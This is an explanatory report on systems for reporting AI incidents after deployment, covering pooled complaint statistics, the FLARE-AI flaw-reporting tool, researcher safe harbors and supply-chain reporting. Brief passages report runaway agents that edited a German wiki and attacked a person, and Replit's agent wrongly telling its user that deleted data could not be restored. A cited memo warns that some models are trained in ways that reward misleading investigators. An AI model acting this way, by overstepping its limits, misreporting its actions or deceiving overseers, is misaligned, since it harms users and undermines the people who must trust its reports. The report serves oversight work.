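OpenAI responded quickly to complaints about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, partly because the examples were funny and easy to share. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, contrast these complaints with Reddit threads from around the same time about people who had developed spiritual delusions while using the chatbot. The threads described severe mental health crises, but OpenAI made no comparable response at the time.

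The proposal, first posted in June 2025, would count complaints instead of relying on them to go viral. People who use a particular AI system, or are otherwise affected by it, report specific bad experiences. An administrator pools the reports as they arrive and acts once they meet a set condition. A developer serving as administrator can withdraw an update, and a hospital that bought the product can change how its staff use it, but a nonprofit would have to go to the press or the courts.

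The closest existing model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), where officials look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing them together.

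### A statistical test for one harmed group

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, provide a test for whether a system harms one group more than others. It compares the group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The administrator first chooses a factor *β*, the degree of over-representation that would be worrying. After *t* reports, the simplest version of the test raises an alarm if the number from the group reaches

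*tβμ* + ½√(2.07 *t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)²/*α*)),

where *μ* is the group's share of users, *k* is the number of groups tested, and *α* is the highest acceptable chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them. The first term is the number of reports expected from a group that is over-represented by exactly *β*. The second is a margin for chance. It allows for the fact that the administrator checks many groups after every report, which gives random variation many opportunities to look like a pattern.

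Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are under 18, but they send 40% of the complaints about dangerous advice. The administrator tests 20 groups, sets *β* at 2 and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Total reports | From users under 18 | Needed for an alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 26 | No |
| 100 | 40 | 43 | No |
| 150 | 60 | 58 | Yes |

The alarm would come after about 126 reports if under-18s sent 40% of the complaints, and after about 2,160 if they sent 25%. It would also take longer for small groups. For a group that made up 1% of users and sent 4% of the reports, the alarm would take about 14,000 reports, or about 1,000 in a version with a less strict guarantee against false alarms.

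Dai and colleagues ran three versions of the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order they arrived, and all three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. This took between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version and on *β*, so the alarm would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Published studies confirmed only later that young men were most at risk.

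However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. The main difficulty is thinking of the right harm in advance and recognizing it when people describe it in different words. Testing more possibilities is a smaller problem, since in the chatbot example, testing 2,000 combinations of group and harm instead of 20 would raise the number of reports needed for an alarm only from about 126 to 187. VAERS also receives mandatory reports from manufacturers and health workers, so the myocarditis result is weaker evidence for a channel that relies on volunteers.

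### What the test assumes about who reports

The administrator has to know what share of users belongs to each group. A developer may know this, but a nonprofit often won't.

The test also can't distinguish a group that suffers more harm from one that is more likely to report it. Suppose a group sends *b* times as many reports per case of harm as users in general. If the test shows that the group is over-represented by a factor of at least *β*, its true risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. With *β* = 2 and *b* = 1.25, under-18s face at least 1.6 times the average risk. If *b* is 2, the minimum falls to 1, so the alarm is no evidence of extra harm. The administrator can't calculate *b* from the reports alone, and has to assume a value or investigate a sample.

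Someone who understood the test could also manipulate it. If the first 100 reports were honest and showed no disparity, 47 fake reports from people posing as under-18s would set off the alarm. In the original example, a developer could suppress the alarm by adding one fake complaint from an adult for every genuine report. The under-18s' share would then drop to 20%, the level the test tolerates.

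Pooling reports works only for systems with many users who can recognize a problem. It could not have found the agents on the German wiki, because those agents had no customers to complain.

The method has seen little real use with AI. One hospital system has collected clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe, which writes notes on medical appointments, but researchers grouped the errors by type afterwards instead of testing the reports as they came in. Dai and colleagues know of no public version for AI in mainstream use.

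Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran a similar project on YouTube's recommendation algorithm in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers installed a browser extension and reported videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that people who did not speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

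### One report for every affected developer

Some flaws affect several companies' models because the models have similar training data or designs. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by researchers at Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a dozen other institutions, would help outsiders report such flaws. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the proposal consists of a standard report, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a coordination centre that would publicly track flaws and what developers did about them.

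Some of the same researchers have since built a tool for the first part and some of the third. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing channels run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the survey found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to warn a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

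FLARE-AI is a free online form that anyone can use to report a flaw in an AI system. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities and accepts nothing further, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the person answers six to about 30 questions. The tool turns the answers into a file that other software can read and suggests recipients. The person can download the file or send it to the recipients they choose.

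Each recipient of a report decides what to check and how to respond. One recipient, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has long coordinated the handling of software flaws. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review each report and, "if warranted", contact the affected companies. They can also publish a note about the flaw under a standard identification number.

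FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Its designers had consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that does not mean these companies have agreed to act on the reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

The survey also found that only the CERT and Google forms included a question about whether the reporter had already made the problem public or was about to. This information matters for measuring lead time.

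### Legal protection and who has adopted it

Researchers who test an AI product without permission may break its terms of service and risk losing their account or being sued. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

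Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that covered AI were much more likely to accept reports of technical attacks than of problems ordinary users encounter. Of these policies, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions change how a model behaves, compared with 45% for harmful output and 17% for invented facts.

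In January 2026, HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's bug reports, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it commits not to sue people for good-faith research on its AI systems and to grant them limited exemptions from its terms of service. HackerOne's announcement (2026) lists Anthropic as a customer but names no company that had adopted the promise. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. Anthropic's policy, for example, asks researchers not to tell the public or third parties about a flaw without notice from the company.

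OpenAI has adopted something close to one part of the proposal, possibly independently. In March 2026, it launched a public program that pays for reports of safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Its older security program had rewarded 409 reports since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about 12 a month. Apparently no major developer has adopted all three parts.

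Developers can promise researchers protection without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they can do this by contract, by publishing what testing they permit and committing not to retaliate. It recommends protecting only researchers who disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information, so that someone who steals data isn't covered.

But these promises protect people who test a company's system. The researchers who found the messages on the German wiki only read public pages, and Scott Shambaugh was the target of an agent's attack. The legal risk for people like them comes from what they publish about a company, and HackerOne's promise does not clearly cover publication.

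### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven dimensions drawn from nine safety-critical industries. The table applies these dimensions to FLARE-AI.

| Dimension | Options | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Mainly learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, companies, employees, outside groups, governments | Anyone reports; developers, security bodies and databases receive |
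| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three |
| How far the risk has developed | From a flaw to actual harm | Any stage |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymous if the reporter wishes |
| What follows | Sharing or publishing information, audit, regulatory action | Sharing information |

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices, because the penalties that hold a company accountable also discourage candid reports. Wei and Heim found that systems that pursue both accountability and candid reporting are rare, and suggest running separate ones. This conflict mainly concerns companies and their employees, since a volunteer who reports a runaway agent has no mistake of their own to admit.

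Separate systems can also suit different reporters. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programs for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. A similar arrangement for AI could give website moderators a form for reporting strange edits and internet addresses, even if they don't know which model was responsible.

### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

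CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued for a hybrid system in which companies would have to report certain incidents, while other organizations and members of the public could report what they noticed. Sidhu and colleagues write that public reports matter because some harms are so diffuse that a developer may not see them, so finding them depends entirely on the people affected. They add that there has been little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge to report.

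A hybrid system could also show who noticed an incident first. If a website owner and a developer both reported the same agent on forms that included the date of detection, officials could calculate the lead time instead of reconstructing it from old posts. The forms would need a common standard, which CSET's proposal includes.

California's emergency office accepts AI incident reports from developers and the public, but is required to review only those from developers. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposes that Congress create a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures and harms.

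Companies that use AI have started to organize their own reporting system. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a plan by an industry alliance that launched on 27 July 2026 and had more than 120 members by early August. The alliance would analyse members' incident reports, notify the parties affected and identify safeguards that keep failing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, so the alliance would lack those developers' logs.

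### Models and agents that no single developer watches

An October 2026 memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University discusses agents that run on downloadable models, where the developer has no logs. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half the downloads were of tools designed for unconstrained environments.

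New York's law applies to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train. In their memo, Matias and Zhang argue that these criteria are a poor guide to the risk from agents. A cheap model that can spend money and change files without supervision may be more dangerous than an expensive one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it.

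The proposal to extend reporting along the supply chain could, for a runaway agent, cover the site that hosted the model, the company that rented out the computers and the person who started the agent. The hosting site knows who downloaded the model but not what it did afterwards. The owner of an attacked website can see what the agent did, but can't tell which model was behind it. Outsiders probably have their best chance of detecting an incident before official bodies do when it involves a runaway agent, because no developer has complete logs.

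Investigators can't rely on an agent's own account, either. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that the deleted data could not be restored. The memo warns that the way some models are trained rewards them for misleading testers and investigators, and that no method yet reliably prevents this. It calls for standards for investigating incidents and less burdensome ways to report them, but these are recommendations to New York, and nobody has tested them as a system.

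### How the designs compare with other fields

Earthquake alerts benefit from fast confirmation, and contests run by the US military's research agency showed how much damage manipulation can do. Unofficial outbreak reports became more useful once the World Health Organization could ask governments to verify them, and ProMED's funding problems showed that even a successful service can be fragile. The table assesses the proposals against these four requirements.

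| | Pooled reports | FLARE-AI | Hybrid system | Reporting along the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use so far with AI | One hospital system | Demonstration with a few recipients | Partial version in California | None |
| Fast confirmation | Poor: it takes many reports | Good for flaws that others can reproduce | Good if officials can demand logs | Mixed: evidence is scattered |
| Resistance to manipulation | Poor without checks on who is reporting | Depends on each recipient | Better: reports can be compared | Mixed: some reporters have conflicts of interest |
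| Duty to respond | None, unless a law adds one | None | Possible by law | Possible by law |
| Stable funding | Poor for nonprofits | Recipients pay for most of the work | Possible from public funds | Unclear |

The most serious weakness is probably that nobody is required to respond to reports. Most of the delay over Grok came after people had complained, so a better reporting form would have achieved little unless somebody had to act on the complaints. The bank complaints system shows that a law can require companies to answer individual complaints, and VAERS shows that officials can look for patterns across reports. A reporting system for AI could do both by giving developers a deadline to answer each report and requiring an official body to analyse the reports together.

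A duty to respond would also require someone to keep the system running. Dai and colleagues note that foundations fund many outside audits and that many of the groups running them eventually close. UberCheats, a widely praised browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. FLARE-AI is probably cheap to run because it does not have to store reports, but someone still has to pay people to check them.

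### Objections and replies

Reports can expose private information. A useful complaint about a chatbot may include a conversation about someone's health, and the test for harmed groups needs details such as age and sex. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by letting people create a report without storing it on a server. Removing names from a shared report is often not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite studies in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data protected this way. Full anonymity would protect reporters better but make fake reports harder to detect. A reasonable compromise is a confidential system, in which the administrator knows who the reporter is but the public does not.

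A report may also accuse the wrong company or person, as Reddit users did in Boston, and the target could sue for defamation. To reduce this risk, a volunteer could publish the messages an agent left and their dates, but send the suspected developer's name only to that company and a coordinator until someone had checked it. However, withholding the name takes pressure off the company. OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki incident the day after researchers publicly named the company.

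Publicity can help attackers, particularly when the same trick works on several companies' models. Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this by warning all the affected developers before the public, but a developer could use the private warning to keep the problem quiet. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly accelerated software companies' fixes, which is a good argument for a deadline after which the reporter may publish. The risk from publicity is smaller when an incident is already over, although publishing the wiki agents' messages did make hoaxes easier.

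The last objection is that easier reporting could overwhelm small developers and volunteer databases, much as AI-written bug reports overwhelmed the curl project. If 1,000 reports each went to ten recipients, and each recipient spent half an hour per report, checking them would take 5,000 hours. A single coordinator that checked each report once and forwarded only the credible ones would need 500 hours for that first check. Longpre and colleagues concede that larger organizations are better able to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. A small database would therefore benefit more from a coordinator that filters reports than from a tool that delivers more of them.
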